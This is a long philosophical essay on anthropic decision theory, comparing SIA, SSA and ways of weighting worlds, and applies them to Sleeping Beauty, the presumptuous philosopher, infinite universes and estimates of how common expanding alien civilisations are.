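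He finds the same problem in Sleeping Beauty, even when the prize is a chocolate eaten on the spot. At each waking, Beauty chooses between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate if a random event with probability p occurs. If two identical chocolates that she forgets are twice as good as one, she is indifferent when p is 1/3. If the second adds nothing, she is indifferent when p is about 0.382, because she then wants the highest chance of at least one chocolate, and the random event gives her two opportunities after tails. Inferring her credence in heads from her bets therefore gives different answers depending on how she values repeated experiences.

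Matolcsi's cleanest test is a bet whose prize is worth the same whatever the outcome, such as a happy planet that appears somewhere far away. He thinks this works for rain or inflation, but not for whether we live in a simulation, because it isn't clear whether the planet would appear inside or outside it. A commenter replied that these are reasons to refine the calculation rather than give up probabilities. Worlds where nothing we do matters can keep whatever probability they have, since they don't affect the decision once we multiply by utility.

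In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi adopts something close to Wei Dai's fourth reading. He weights worlds by how much he cares about them, then separately considers how much influence he has in each. He puts only about 0.1% of his concern on worlds chosen for their mathematical simplicity. He spreads the rest over worlds that appeal to him for other reasons, such as being dramatic or beautiful.

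His behaviour is much less unusual than these weights suggest. The world around him looks as if it follows simple physical laws, so most of his influence is probably in simple worlds, and he puts the share in all the others at about 20%. He seems to live at an important time in a simple world, which reduces that share to 10%, and he has little idea how to improve a world that only appears to follow physical laws, which reduces it to about 1%. He admits that the numbers are more or less made up, but they show how much his concern for a world can differ from its weight in his decisions, since the simple worlds get a thousandth of his concern and 99% of the weight.

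Wei Dai's reading would also change how to interpret ADT's inputs. Halfers and thirders agree on the odds of a coin toss, but two ADT agents with the same evidence and the same views about their copies could still weight whole universes differently. If those weights are degrees of caring, neither agent need be mistaken.

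## Which ways of weighting worlds compete?

Two ADT agents can agree on the probability of every possible world and still disagree about which worlds to plan for, because they disagree about what their choices achieve in each one. The decision-relevance proposal includes several methods of estimating this, and it defines an ADT implementation as one of these methods together with the beliefs behind it. Some of the methods give the same weights as SSA or SIA, and others match no familiar rule about probability.

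### Three possible worlds

We can compare the methods on three equally probable worlds. Here a "copy" is a civilisation that contains an exact copy of the decision-maker, with the same situation and evidence. Units measure the resources a civilisation's descendants will eventually control.

- Sparse has one civilisation, which is a copy of ours and gains 100 units.
- Middle has 20 civilisations, which gain 50 units each. Ten of them are copies.
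- Crowded has 1,000 civilisations, which gain 1,000 units between them. A hundred of them are copies, and each copy gains 2 units.

An exact copy of us must see what we see, a sky with no sign of aliens. In worlds with more civilisations, a smaller share of them see such a sky, so copies of us make up a smaller share.

| What gives a world its weight | Sparse : Middle : Crowded | Share of total weight | Matching anthropic rule |
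|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it contains a copy | 1 : 1 : 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | SSA, smallest reference class |
| Resources of our own descendants | 100 : 50 : 2 | 66%, 33%, 1% | None |
| Copies as a share of civilisations | 1 : 0.5 : 0.1 | 63%, 31%, 6% | SSA, members of all civilisations that have not yet expanded |
| Number of copies | 1 : 10 : 100 | 1%, 9%, 90% | SIA |
| Resources of all copies' descendants | 100 : 500 : 200 | 13%, 63%, 25% | None |
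| Those resources as a share of all resources | 1 : 0.5 : 0.2 | 59%, 29%, 12% | None |
| Resources of exact and approximate copies' descendants | 100 : 750 : 600 | 7%, 52%, 41% | None |
| Resources of all civilisations, if the people who shape them choose alike | 100 : 1,000 : 1,000 | 5%, 48%, 48% | None |

The row for approximate copies assumes that they live in half of the civilisations that aren't exact copies.

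Suppose humanity can fund only one of two programmes. Each would improve whatever the weighting method counts by 1%, but one works only if we have no neighbours and the other only if we do. Someone who counts her own descendants' resources compares 100 with 52 and funds the first. Someone who counts the resources of all the copies' descendants compares 100 with 700 and funds the second. An average utilitarian who counts shares of resources compares 1 with 0.7 and funds the first.

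People who weight the three worlds differently could agree on every fact about them and still disagree about whether other people's matching choices should count, how similar those people have to be, and whether to measure the stakes by counting copies, adding up resources or taking a share.

### Counting copies

The simplest method gives equal weight to every world that contains at least one copy. This matches SSA with the smallest reference class, which contains only observers with exactly the same evidence. An agent using that class rules out the worlds where nobody has her evidence and keeps the others in proportion to their non-anthropic probabilities. The proposal recommends this method for causal decision theorists who care mainly about the near future. When such a person decides how to relieve a famine, she ignores what her copies do, and the famine is the same size in all three worlds.

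The smallest reference class determines only the agent's credences. Cook's study for the Center on Long-Term Risk combines this class with evidential decision theory (EDT). The agent keeps the same credences but multiplies the stakes in each world by the number of copies who will act as she does.

Measuring copies as a share of civilisations corresponds to SSA with a wider reference class of everyone in a civilisation that hasn't yet begun to expand. If civilisations have equal populations, the chance that a random member of this class lives in a copy of ours is 100% in Sparse, 50% in Middle and 10% in Crowded.

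Cook also considers a class that includes the observers whom expanding civilisations later create. He assumes that these observers far outnumber everyone who lived before the expansion, and that their number is proportional to the space their civilisations control. Measured by units of space, there is one copy per 100 units in Sparse, 10 per 1,000 in Middle and 100 per 1,000 in Crowded. The weights are therefore 1:1:10, so widening the class raises Crowded's share of the weight from 6% to 83%.

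Weighting worlds by the share of civilisations seems hard to justify. The existence of ten other civilisations doesn't make a famine that she relieves in Middle any smaller. The method would suit an average utilitarian who counts every civilisation equally, whatever its size, but that is an unusual view.

Weighting worlds by their number of copies gives the same weights as SIA. This suits an evidential decision theorist when each copy's choice does the same amount of good, since ten copies that each relieve a famine do ten times as much good as one copy.

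Nobody can count exact copies directly, so Cook counts civilisations that resemble ours in a few ways and assumes that the number of exact copies is proportional to that count. Each of these civilisations appeared about 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet that is about 4.5 billion years old and will stay habitable for roughly another billion, and sees no expanding civilisations.

A small universe might contain no copies of us, but the universe may be infinite. Cook cites the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that an identical copy of you is about 10^(10^29) metres away. Cook therefore works with averages over regions the size of the observable universe, and the small numbers in the table can be read as such averages.

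### From copies to resources

The proposal favours the methods that count resources, at least for people who are impartial and care about the far future. The number of copies matters to an evidential decision theorist because her choice is evidence of what they will all choose. If twice the resources do twice as much good, she should also weight each copy by the resources it controls. If our descendants will control far more than we do, she should use the descendants' resources, because they will control most of what a decision affects. These steps change the weights from 1:10:100 to 100:500:200. Middle now has the most weight, because each copy in Crowded gets only 2 units of resources.

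This argument assumes that value rises in proportion to resources. Suppose instead that the value of a civilisation rises with the square root of its resources, so that four times the resources do twice as much good. Then a copy is worth 10 in Sparse, about 7.1 in Middle and about 1.4 in Crowded. Multiplying by the number of copies gives roughly 10:71:141, so Crowded has the most weight again.

The argument also assumes that the effects of a decision last until our descendants expand. If they don't, someone who cares about the far future should go back to counting copies. So two total utilitarians with the same values could use different methods because one expects her influence to last longer.

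Writers on alien civilisations have used the label "ADT with total utilitarianism" both for counting copies and for counting the resources of those copies' descendants. This is confusing, because the first method gives Crowded 90% of the weight and the second gives it 25%.

Average utilitarians weight worlds by shares of resources, assuming that civilisations create people in proportion to the resources they control. Sparse gets the most weight because our descendants are its whole population. Crowded gets slightly more weight by this measure than by share of civilisations, because copies there gain 2 units each while the other civilisations average less than 1.

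But the result depends on whom the average includes, as it did when Armstrong added outsiders to the coupon case. Suppose an average utilitarian also cares about a distant population that controls 10,000 units in every world and is unaffected by her decision. The copies' shares become 100/10,100, 500/11,000 and 200/11,000, or about 1:4.6:1.8, which is close to the 1:5:2 of someone who adds up the resources. This change occurs only if the distant population is the same size in all three worlds. If distant regions are as sparse or as crowded as her own in each world, including them leaves the original shares unchanged.

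None of the resource-weighted methods matches a standard rule for assigning probabilities. A commenter on Cook's study suggested looking for a rule that does, which he called a "consequence indication assumption". SIA weights a world by how likely it is to produce selves like yours, while the suggested rule would weight it by how likely it is to produce paths from such selves to consequences you care about. This would make the weights part of epistemology, but two people with the same evidence would have different credences if they cared about different things.

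### A causal decision theorist's reply

The argument for counting resources assumes EDT. The proposal rejects CDT because CDT supposedly either conflicts with physics or can't be combined with values that treat all copies and all times alike.

A causal decision theorist can answer both charges because she can accept that her copies will choose as she does and can care about their welfare as much as her own.

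She can also reject the weights that the proposal gives her. For someone who cares about the far future, these are 100:50:2, assuming equal credence in the three worlds. If she uses SIA, her credences are in the ratio 1:10:100. Multiplying them by what her own descendants gain in each world gives 100:500:200, the weights that the proposal favours for exact copies, even though she counts only her own choice. An evidential decision theorist who uses SIA counts the copies twice, as she did with the coupon, and gets 100:5,000:20,000.

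When only exact copies count, then, a causal decision theorist can reach the same weights by using SIA. She can't do so when people who merely resemble her also count. She knows roughly when her civilisation appeared, so she gives no credence to being someone whose civilisation appeared at another time, and that person's resources add nothing to her weights. The credences that Cooper and colleagues constructed for this purpose could make such people count, but those credences were already hard to regard as beliefs about who she is.

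### Beyond exact copies

Armstrong imagines a mystical brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with each other. A causal decision theorist would see no reason to accept the brand. But if she and the others had a common ancestor, the ancestor would want them all to accept it, along with any other brand with the same effect. Armstrong adds that people who can bind themselves in advance can get the same result without magic.

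This fits Sleeping Beauty well, because her Sunday self is in effect a common ancestor who can plan for both wakings. Civilisations that arose on different planets have no such ancestor, so someone who links her choices with theirs has to rely on the resemblance between them.

An approximate copy reasons as the agent does, but its civilisation may have appeared at another time, so it doesn't have to see an empty sky at our date. Its weight therefore varies with the number of civilisations in a different way from an exact copy's. As civilisations become more common, the resources of exact copies' descendants rise at first, then fall once expanding civilisations begin to crowd each other, because fewer civilisations at our date still see an empty sky. The resources of approximate copies' descendants rise until civilisations have taken all the available space, and then stay level.

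Cook leaves near-identical agents out of his calculation. He points out that this makes no difference if counting them would increase every weight by the same proportion. In the table, however, counting them adds nothing to Sparse's weight, increases Middle's by half and triples Crowded's.

The widest method in the table counts the resources of all civilisations. It depends on a link between people the proposal calls shapers. A civilisation's shapers are the smallest group whose characteristics would predict its eventual impact 80% as well as studying the whole civilisation would. On Earth they might be the ten most influential people in AI if power is concentrated, or the top 10,000 if it is spread out.

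Natural selection, the spread of ideas and competition for power might produce similar shapers everywhere. If so, shapers in different civilisations would resemble one another more than randomly chosen members would, and one shaper's choice would be evidence about the others'. If they all choose alike, each world's weight is its total resources, whether 20 civilisations or 1,000 share them.

This method requires the agent to be one of Earth's shapers or her decisions to be correlated with theirs. Under the proposal, she should act as if this were true, but most people have little reason to think it is true of them. The method also treats a unit of resources as equally valuable whoever controls it. If she decides to spread her own civilisation's values, shapers elsewhere who make the same decision will spread theirs, and she may not like the result. Armstrong set aside the same problem by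 leaving negotiation between agents with different goals out of his theory.

### Life only on Earth

SIA and ADT with total utilitarianism give the same advice as long as only exact copies count. In an online discussion of alien life, Armstrong gave an example where they differ. He compared a theory on which only Earth has life, and was certain to have it, with one on which every planet has a 50% chance of life.

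SIA favours the Earth-only theory by two to one, because that theory makes our existence certain and the other gives it only an even chance. The inhabitants of other planets don't help the second theory, because none of them is in our situation. Armstrong grants that a theory on which only worlds almost exactly like Earth have life starts out improbable, since it takes more detail to state, but SIA doesn't count against it.

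A total utilitarian who uses anthropic decision theory also takes into account people on planets with a different history who reason as she does. There are far more of them if life is common, so she gives much more weight to the theory that life is common.

To see how strong the correlation has to be, suppose there are a million planets, and one inhabited planet in a thousand produces people who reason roughly as we do. The second theory then predicts about 500 such planets, as well as an even chance of ours. If we multiply those 500 by the strength of the correlation, c, the weights of the two theories are 1 and 0.5 + 500c, ignoring their prior probabilities. The second theory has more weight whenever c is above 0.001. Even a very weak correlation would therefore reverse SIA's ranking of the two theories, though the ranking stands if there is no correlation.

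### What could show that distant choices correlate?

Exact copies don't raise this question. For other agents, the strength of the link is an empirical matter, which Armstrong leaves open.

Beauty has to learn something new about the others from her own choice. It isn't enough that people often choose alike, as she and the man in the street do when they see a £20 note.

A simple model shows how this depends on her existing knowledge. Suppose some unknown fraction of the people in her position across the universe will cooperate in a certain kind of dilemma, and she starts out thinking every fraction is equally likely. She should expect 2/3 of the others to cooperate if she cooperates, and 1/3 if she refuses. Now suppose she has already watched 98 of them choose, and half cooperated. She should then expect 51/101 of the rest to cooperate if she does, and 50/101 if she refuses, a difference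 of about one percentage point.

So her choice is better evidence about the others when she knows less about them, but the strength of that evidence depends on her starting assumptions. The difference of 1/3 came from assuming that every fraction was equally likely. Her choice would have been no evidence about the others if she had been certain that exactly half of them cooperate, and conclusive evidence if she had been certain that they all choose alike. Nobody has ever observed an alien choosing anything, so we have no observations that favour one of these assumptions over the others, and our ignorance leaves the strength of the correlation open.

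Experiments on humans would help to some extent. Researchers could measure how well one person's choice predicts what strangers do in the same dilemma, especially strangers from cultures that developed separately. A close match would suggest that some arguments persuade almost anyone who can follow them, perhaps including people on other planets. But a decision-maker who had seen the data would know how people like her choose before she chose, so her own decision would give her less new evidence about what others do. And since all humans share one evolutionary history, even data on a million people may reveal little about how much civilisations vary.

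The case for a link between shapers has the same weakness. A person's decision might give her evidence about what natural selection and competition produce, but she already has most of that evidence if she knows some history and her own character.

Cook mentions a better source of evidence, which we don't have. Advanced civilisations might simulate many younger ones to learn about the values and behaviour of neighbours they expect to meet. Such simulations could show directly how strongly choices correlate. The civilisations running them would also have less to learn about their neighbours from their own choices.

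A weak correlation could still matter if there are enough approximate copies. In the table, a correlation of 1% with all the other civilisations changes the ratio only from 100:500:200 to 100:505:208. But exact copies are unrealistically common in the table. If there were a million approximate copies for every exact one, each with similar resources, a correlation of 1% would give the approximate copies 10,000 times the combined weight of the exact ones.

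Even agents who reason in the same way may act differently if their evidence differs. The date when a civilisation appeared matters to whether it should prepare for neighbours, which is the sort of question these weights are supposed to help with, though it has no obvious bearing on whether to keep a promise. If every civilisation follows the policy "prepare only if your civilisation appeared late", the early ones won't prepare and the late ones will. An agent could treat her whole policy, instead of her single act, as linked to other agents' policies. But she would then have to work out what is best at every date, and her choice for her own date would affect only civilisations that appeared at about the same time.

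In Conitzer's example of the white and black rooms, Beauty lost money because she counted her choices in black rooms only in the worlds that were still possible after she had seen white. Someone who sees an empty sky and counts approximate copies risks the same mistake. Suppose we add a fourth world, Full, with 10,000 civilisations that can all see their neighbours. The methods based on exact copies give Full no weight. But approximate copies of her may live there, and if she counts them in other worlds, she should count them in Full too, even though she can tell from her own sky that Full isn't the actual world. A committed updateless agent will accept this, but anyone who finds it absurd has a reason to count only exact copies.

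## Should an agent stake almost everything on the worlds with the most copies?

If an agent weights worlds by the number of copies in them, a world with enough copies can outweigh all the others, however strong the evidence against it. SIA has the same feature, and Bostrom (2002) argues against it in *Anthropic Bias* with a story about a presumptuous philosopher.

Suppose physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. The first implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies that it contains a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists have no reason to favour either theory and are preparing a simple experiment that will refute one of them. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because, by SIA, the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely, since it implies a trillion times as many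 observers.

Bostrom doubts this reasoning. He also gives a smaller case, in which an incubator creates either one person or a million, depending on a wheel of fortune that gives the million only a one in 1,000 chance. Under SIA, anyone who wakes up there should be 99.9% sure that the million exist, because the probability of each outcome is multiplied by the number of people in it, which gives 1/1,000 × 1,000,000 against 999/1,000 × 1.

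### The philosopher's bets

Armstrong widens the gap between the universes to a factor of 10^24 by giving the small one only a trillion observers. He also assumes one philosopher in the small universe and 10^24 in the large one, because the difference in observers isn't enough to produce the paradox. If each universe contained exactly one such philosopher, the universes would be equally likely under SIA. He would be 10^24 times more likely to exist as some observer in the large universe, but 10^24 times less likely to be the philosopher there.

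Suppose someone offers every philosopher a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the universe is large. All the philosophers reason alike, so their decisions are linked. A selfish philosopher loses x in the small universe and gains 1 − x in the large one. He pays up to 50p, which means that he bets at even odds. A total utilitarian counts everyone's coupon, so his expected gain is:

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 10^24 × (1 − x)

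This is positive until x is within about a trillion-trillionth of a pound of £1, so he accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one.

Armstrong concludes that the paradox disappears. The selfish philosopher bets as the physicists would, and the altruist's odds reflect how many people the bet pays. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Decision Theory VI*, he suggests that intuitions about the philosopher and Beauty differ because people assume that Beauty cares about her other waking and that the philosopher doesn't care about his copies.

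The same post describes a case in which extreme betting odds clearly don't reflect beliefs. After tails, the incubator creates two copies who hate each other, so each counts the other's gain as an equal loss to herself. Her gain from the coupon and her copy's gain cancel at any price, so she won't pay anything for it. She bets as if she were certain the coin landed heads, though she knows it was fair.

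But "selfish" can describe two kinds of agent, and Armstrong doesn't say here which he means. His even odds are right for a psychologically selfish philosopher. A physically selfish philosopher cares only about one body. If that body is certain to exist in the large universe but has only a 1 in 10^24 chance of existing in the small one, he has almost nothing to lose in the small universe. He should then bet as SIA recommends, as the physically selfish Sleeping Beauty should.

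Other values give other odds:

| What the philosopher values | Stakes in the small universe | Stakes in the large universe | Odds he accepts on the large universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himself, psychologically | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Himself, physically | 10^−24 | 1 | 10^24 to 1 |
| Everyone's total welfare | 1 | 10^24 | 10^24 to 1 |
| Himself, and each copy a billionth as much | 1 | 10^15 | 10^15 to 1 |
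| Average welfare of all observers | 10^−12 | 10^−12 | 1 to 1 |
| The same average, with 10^40 outsiders in either universe | 10^−40 | 10^−16 | 10^24 to 1 |

In the online discussion *Papers framing anthropic questions as decision problems*, Armstrong admits that he gave the philosopher simple utilities, either altruistic or selfish. This matters because even the man in the fourth row, who would give up a pound only if it brought his copies a billion pounds, has so many copies that he still accepts odds of a million billion to one. He would settle on even odds only if he were almost perfectly selfish or used some form of averaging.

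### Does the paradox disappear?

Armstrong has a good case as long as the two theories are equally likely. Suppose an altruist must press one of two buttons before a coin lands. The first helps one person if the coin lands heads, and the second helps a trillion trillion people if it lands tails. She can press the second without presuming that the coin will land tails. The total utilitarian's bet has the same structure once we count everyone who makes it.

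His odds also change with the number of payouts. Suppose a lottery in each universe picks one philosopher and cancels all the other bets. Only one payout is then at stake in either universe, so he wants even odds. Bostrom's philosopher would also want even odds if he considered only his own bet, but for a different reason. He would still be sure the universe was large, and would think his bet was almost certain to be cancelled.

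In ordinary bets, though, the utilitarian acts just as Bostrom's philosopher does. He even agrees that the experiment isn't worth doing. Suppose that each philosopher must back one theory and wins £1 if it is true. Without the experiment, they all back the large universe. A perfect experiment would change their choice only in the small universe, where one philosopher would win £1 as a result. If the experiment costs each philosopher £c, its expected benefit is £1/2 and its expected total cost is £(1 + 10^24)c/2, so it is worth doing only if c is less than about a trillion trillionth.

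Contrary evidence does not change his behaviour much either. Suppose the physicists run an experiment that errs once in a million times, and the result favours the small universe. He updates like anyone else and becomes almost certain that the universe is small. But he multiplies the remaining one-in-a-million chance that it is large by 10^24 linked bets, so he still accepts odds of 10^18 to one on the large universe.

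ADT therefore removes the presumptuous belief but leaves the behaviour. Armstrong partly concedes this. He says the altruist's bets are no more counter-intuitive than maximising expected utility when utilities are large and probabilities very small, though many people find that very counter-intuitive too.

### Tiny probabilities of vast numbers

Philosophers can also consider theories that physicists don't take seriously, and Carlsmith suggests some. You might leave your room and find a huge crowd of people just like you, all coming out of identical rooms. Or the universe might consist of a civilisation obsessed with simulating your present experience over and over.

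He compares these hypotheses to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a mugger promises you an enormous benefit if you hand over your money. The mugger can increase the promised benefit faster than you reduce the probability that he will deliver it. Similarly, you can add people in your situation to a hypothesis faster than its prior probability falls. For an ADT agent who adds up everyone's welfare, this is the original mugging, because each extra copy adds to the value at stake.

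Physical limits on the number of copies offer some protection. Ćirković objects in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* that SIA would favour 10^99 observers in a planetary system over 10^9, although thermodynamics limits how much information a given supply of energy can process, and so how many observers it can support. But the protection depends on how sure the agent is of the physics. If it assigns a probability of 10^−50 to the limit being mistaken and 10^99 copies existing, the expected number of copies from that possibility is 10^49, far more than 10^9.

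Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, identify three premises that together let vast numbers dominate arguments about the far future. The first is that value is additive, so the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the lives or events in it. The second is that value is impartial, so every location counts equally. The third is that the agent is risk-neutral, so a gamble is worth its expected value. Total utilitarians accept all three, and the usual replies reject at least one.

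Bounding utility means giving up additivity. The simplest version caps the total value of the winnings. If no quantity of winnings is worth more than a million single prizes, the total utilitarian's odds fall from 10^24 to one to a million to one, and an experiment that errs one time in a million can bring him back to roughly even odds.

But an impartial agent would presumably apply the bound to all the welfare in a universe, and the effect then depends on where the bound lies. Suppose that a universe with total welfare W has utility W/(W + K), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it, where K is the welfare at which utility is one half. If every observer has one unit of welfare and K is 10^30, the philosopher accepts odds of about 10^12 to one on the large universe. If K is 10^20, the large universe already has nearly the maximum utility, so extra welfare there adds very little, and he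 wants odds of 10^8 to one in the other direction. In both cases he stakes almost everything on one universe, but which one depends on K, and few people could choose K with any confidence.

Averaging is more promising in the original story. Philosophers make up the same share of observers in both universes, so someone who averages over all observers bets at even odds. But adding outsiders can change those odds, as it did with Beauty's coupon. With 10^40 outsiders, as in the last row of the table, the odds return to a trillion trillion to one. Carlsmith notes that enough outsiders in the reference class would make an SSA user just as presumptuous.

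An agent could instead give up risk neutrality by ignoring very small probabilities. This would stop the mugger, but it wouldn't affect Bostrom's story, where the large universe has a probability of 1/2.

The remaining reply is to accept the result. Carlsmith is open to this for SIA because the alternatives have problems of their own and the philosopher's reasoning extends naturally from the thirder's. He compares SIA to total utilitarianism, which implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very good ones. In both cases, he thinks, some philosophers sacrifice too much theoretically to avoid one unwelcome conclusion. He considers the muggings a reason to worry, but not yet a reason to give up either SIA or expected utility.

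He adds that nobody should be certain of SIA, which makes its conclusion less extreme in practice. Someone who gives SIA a probability of 1% and SSA 99%, and averages their answers, is only about 50.5% confident of the large universe. Caring only slightly about her copies does not moderate an ADT agent's decisions in this way, as the billionth part in the table shows. Accepting the result is a larger commitment for her, since it governs what she does and not just what she believes.

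### Infinitely many observers

Bostrom's last argument against SIA is that if an infinite universe, with infinitely many observers, has any prior probability above zero, SIA raises that probability to one. He thinks that whether the universe is finite is an open scientific question, which nobody can settle just by noticing that they exist. Ćirković points out that the philosopher's story works only if the universe is assumed to be finite, because SIA would otherwise favour an infinite universe over both theories.

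SIA can fail even if every possible world is finite. It multiplies each world's prior probability by the number of observers in one's situation, then divides by the sum of these products, which is the expected number of such observers, so that the credences add up to one. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of two copies, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on. Every product is 1, so the sum is infinite. SIA would then require equal credence in infinitely many worlds, and such credences cannot add up to one.

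SIA also can't easily compare one infinite world with another. In Carlsmith's example, God tosses a coin and creates an infinite line of people. If it lands heads, one person in every million gets a red jacket and the rest get blue ones. If it lands tails, everyone gets a red jacket. You wake up in a red jacket, which seems to be strong evidence for tails. But both worlds contain infinitely many people in red jackets, so SIA gives no answer. Carlsmith reports that Paul Christiano calls this a "double whammy", because SIA first makes you certain that the world is infinite and then fails in infinite worlds.

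One could instead count people in red jackets per mile of the line, which favours tails by a million to one. However, the line after heads contains infinitely many people with red jackets and infinitely many without, so God could rearrange them until every second person wore red. The odds on tails would then fall to two to one, even though nobody had changed jackets. Carlsmith lists this sensitivity to rearrangement among the problems with using densities, along with the possibility that the density has no limiting value.

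SSA has the opposite bias, because it weights each world by the share of the reference class who are in your situation. If you have narrowed your position to a finite group and the reference class is infinite, that share is zero, so SSA gives infinite worlds probability zero. If both the group and the reference class are infinite, as with the jackets, the share is undefined.

Carlsmith offers a partial defence of SIA's certainty. If God creates people by drawing them from a hat that contains infinitely many possible people in your situation, a finite number of draws would have given you no chance of existing. So it isn't so strange to infer from your existence that there were infinitely many draws. Carlsmith doesn't find this very comforting, and is more reassured that expected utility theory and total utilitarianism also run into trouble with infinities but remain useful.

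Armstrong claims that ADT can still work where both rules break down. He says that if the agents' utilities are bounded, or if they have a finite number of options, ADT works exactly as it does with finitely many agents. He is right that ADT never requires dividing by the number of observers. A psychologically selfish philosopher stands to lose once in the small universe and gain once in the large one, even if the large one contains infinitely many copies of him, so he still pays 50p.

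A total utilitarian is in more trouble, and having only two options doesn't save her. Return to the worlds with two, four, eight and more copies, and number them from 1. Each copy may accept or refuse a bet that wins £1 in the odd-numbered worlds and loses £1 in the even-numbered ones. World n has a probability of 1/2^n and contains 2^n copies, so the expected total from accepting is:

1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

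This series has no sum. If she adds the worlds in order, the running total alternates between 1 and 0. If she takes two odd-numbered worlds for every even-numbered one, it grows without limit, and if she does the reverse, it falls without limit. She has no reason to prefer any of these orders, so she can't say whether accepting is better than refusing, even though every world is finite and nobody wins or loses more than £1.

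Some divergent cases are easier. If one option gives every copy £1 and another gives every copy £2, both have infinite expected totals, but the second is better in every world. She could choose the second by comparing the options world by world, but this method goes beyond maximising expected utility and doesn't help with the alternating bet.

Bounded utility does help if the bound applies to the total and not just to each person's welfare. If neither the winnings nor the losses in a world can count for more than 1,000 prizes, the series converges and accepting is worth about 0.35 of a prize. With a bound of 500 prizes, accepting is worth about 0.65 of a prize.

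The earlier difficulty returns in a stronger form if the bound applies to all the welfare in a world. If infinitely many people already live well there, utility is at its maximum and no act can raise it, so the agent ignores that world when she decides, much as she would often give infinite worlds no credence under SSA. If her choice benefits infinitely many people and harms infinitely many others, she must decide how to value the result before she can apply any bound.

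An agent with infinitely many options may have no best choice even if her utility is bounded. Suppose she may name any positive whole number k and receives a utility of 1 − 1/k. Her utility never exceeds 1, but a larger number is always better. ADT therefore needs both of Armstrong's conditions to identify a best option in every such case. A bound on utility ensures that expected utilities are finite once each world has a value, and a finite list of options ensures that one of them is at least as good as all the others.

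## How do the weights change conclusions about alien civilisations?

Researchers have worked out the rival weights in most detail for the question of how many other civilisations will spread through space. We see no sign of any, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. This is evidence against worlds where such civilisations are very common, while weighting worlds by the number of copies of us counts against worlds where they are very rare, because few people like us exist there.

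A 2019 model introduces the argument with round numbers. The observable universe contains about 10^22 stars, and the model compares three hypotheses, in which civilisations appear once per 10^10, 10^20 or 10^30 stars. On the first, there would be 10^12 civilisations in the observable universe. Most would have appeared before us, and at least one would almost certainly have tried to settle the Milky Way by now, so the absence of visible aliens all but rules this hypothesis out. The second predicts only 100 civilisations in the observable universe, so it is not very surprising that none has reached us. The third predicts one civilisation in every hundred million regions of that size.

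Seeing no aliens does little to help us choose between the second and third hypotheses. But in a large enough universe, there are 10^10 times as many copies of us under the second as under the third. If the two are initially equally plausible, a total utilitarian who uses ADT should act as if she were almost certain of the second, and someone who uses SIA should actually be almost certain of it. Even if she initially thought the third a million times more likely, the second would still have 10,000 times as much weight.

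### What an empty sky allows

The full model replaces the three hypotheses with a continuous range of values for f, the fraction of Earth-like planets that eventually produce a civilisation that spreads between galaxies. This fraction is the product of three chances: that life appears, that it becomes intelligent, and that the resulting civilisation sends probes to other galaxies. The prior for the first chance has a median of one appearance of life per 10^100 planets and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

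If probes travel at 80% of the speed of light, there are about 1.74 × 10^16 planets from which a civilisation could have reached us by now. Call this number N. The probability that none did is (1 − f)^N, or approximately e^(−fN). If we hold fixed the chance that a civilisation sends probes, the number of copies of us is proportional to f. The weight of each value is then:

weight(f) = prior(f) × f × e^(−fN)

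For small values of f, the weight rises with f because there are more copies. Once f is well above 1/N, the exponential factor drives the weight towards zero. If the prior gives roughly equal probability to each power of ten in this range, the weight per power of ten peaks at 1/N, or 5.7 × 10^−17, and the median is about 0.69/N, or 4.0 × 10^−17. This short calculation nearly reproduces the published figures of 5.6 × 10^−17 for the peak and 3.9 × 10^−17 for the median.

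The prior matters little as long as it leaves some reasonable probability for values near 1/N. Moving the centre of the prior for life from once per 10^100 planets to once per planet changes the median of f only from 3.9 × 10^−17 to 4.0 × 10^−17.

A simulation then calculates which civilisations reach each part of space first. About 100,000 random points represent some 400 billion galaxies, and civilisations appear and spread among them until 60 billion years after the Big Bang. At the median value of f, probes from Earth arrive first in only 0.5% of the space they can reach. Lower values of f leave more room for us, so averaging over all values raises our expected share to 5%, with other civilisations already holding the rest when we arrive.

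If we never expanded, alien civilisations would eventually settle 64% of our 5% of the reachable universe. The remaining 36%, which is less than 2% of the reachable universe, would stay empty. (The model's summary rounds the 64% and 36% to 70% and 30%.)

These shares don't depend much on how fast probes travel. Probes twice as fast could have reached us from eight times the volume, so an empty sky would imply that civilisations are eight times rarer. But each civilisation could also spread through eight times the volume, so the two effects cancel.

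The timing of planet formation matters more. If planets and civilisations tend to appear earlier than the model assumes, other civilisations would take only 49% of our share if we were absent. If they tend to appear later, others would take 81%. Late formation gets more weight because more civilisations then appear at our date and each gets more space. In the cases the model compares, late formation gets about 7.5 times the weight of the standard assumption, which gets about six times the weight of early formation.

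One commenter accepted the general range but doubted the specific estimates. He also thought the prior was too pessimistic about space travel, because it gives a civilisation only about a 10% chance of spreading on average. The model's author agreed about the average but said it hardly affects f. If civilisations are more likely to spread, they must appear less often to explain the empty sky, so the product of the two stays about the same. The author had little confidence in the exact distribution of f, but thought that aliens would occupy between 30% and 95% of space in our absence if travel between galaxies is possible.

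### From copies to colonised space

The 2019 model counts copies, but a copy whose civilisation never leaves its planet has little influence on the far future. Brian Tomasik made this point on his website, Reducing Suffering, by comparing two explanations for why we see no alien civilisations.

Under the first explanation, only one planet in 10^12 develops a technological civilisation, but each one that does has a 10% chance of spreading. Under the second, one planet in 10^4 develops one, but something prevents them all from spreading. Tomasik considered the second explanation a thousand times less likely than the first before any anthropic reasoning. But it allows 10^8 times as many civilisations like ours, so SIA makes it 100,000 times more likely than the first. This is Katja Grace's "SIA doomsday" argument, which concludes that we will probably never colonise space.

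Tomasik thought that someone who accepted this conclusion should still act as if colonisation were possible, because her choices matter much more if it is. In February 2015 he adopted Armstrong's theory, so he no longer had to settle what she should believe. He proposed weighting each hypothesis by its prior probability times the volume of space that planets containing her copies will colonise. If each civilisation that spreads gets the same amount of space, ten million copies whose civilisations each have a one-in-a-million chance of spreading count the same as ten copies whose civilisations are sure to spread.

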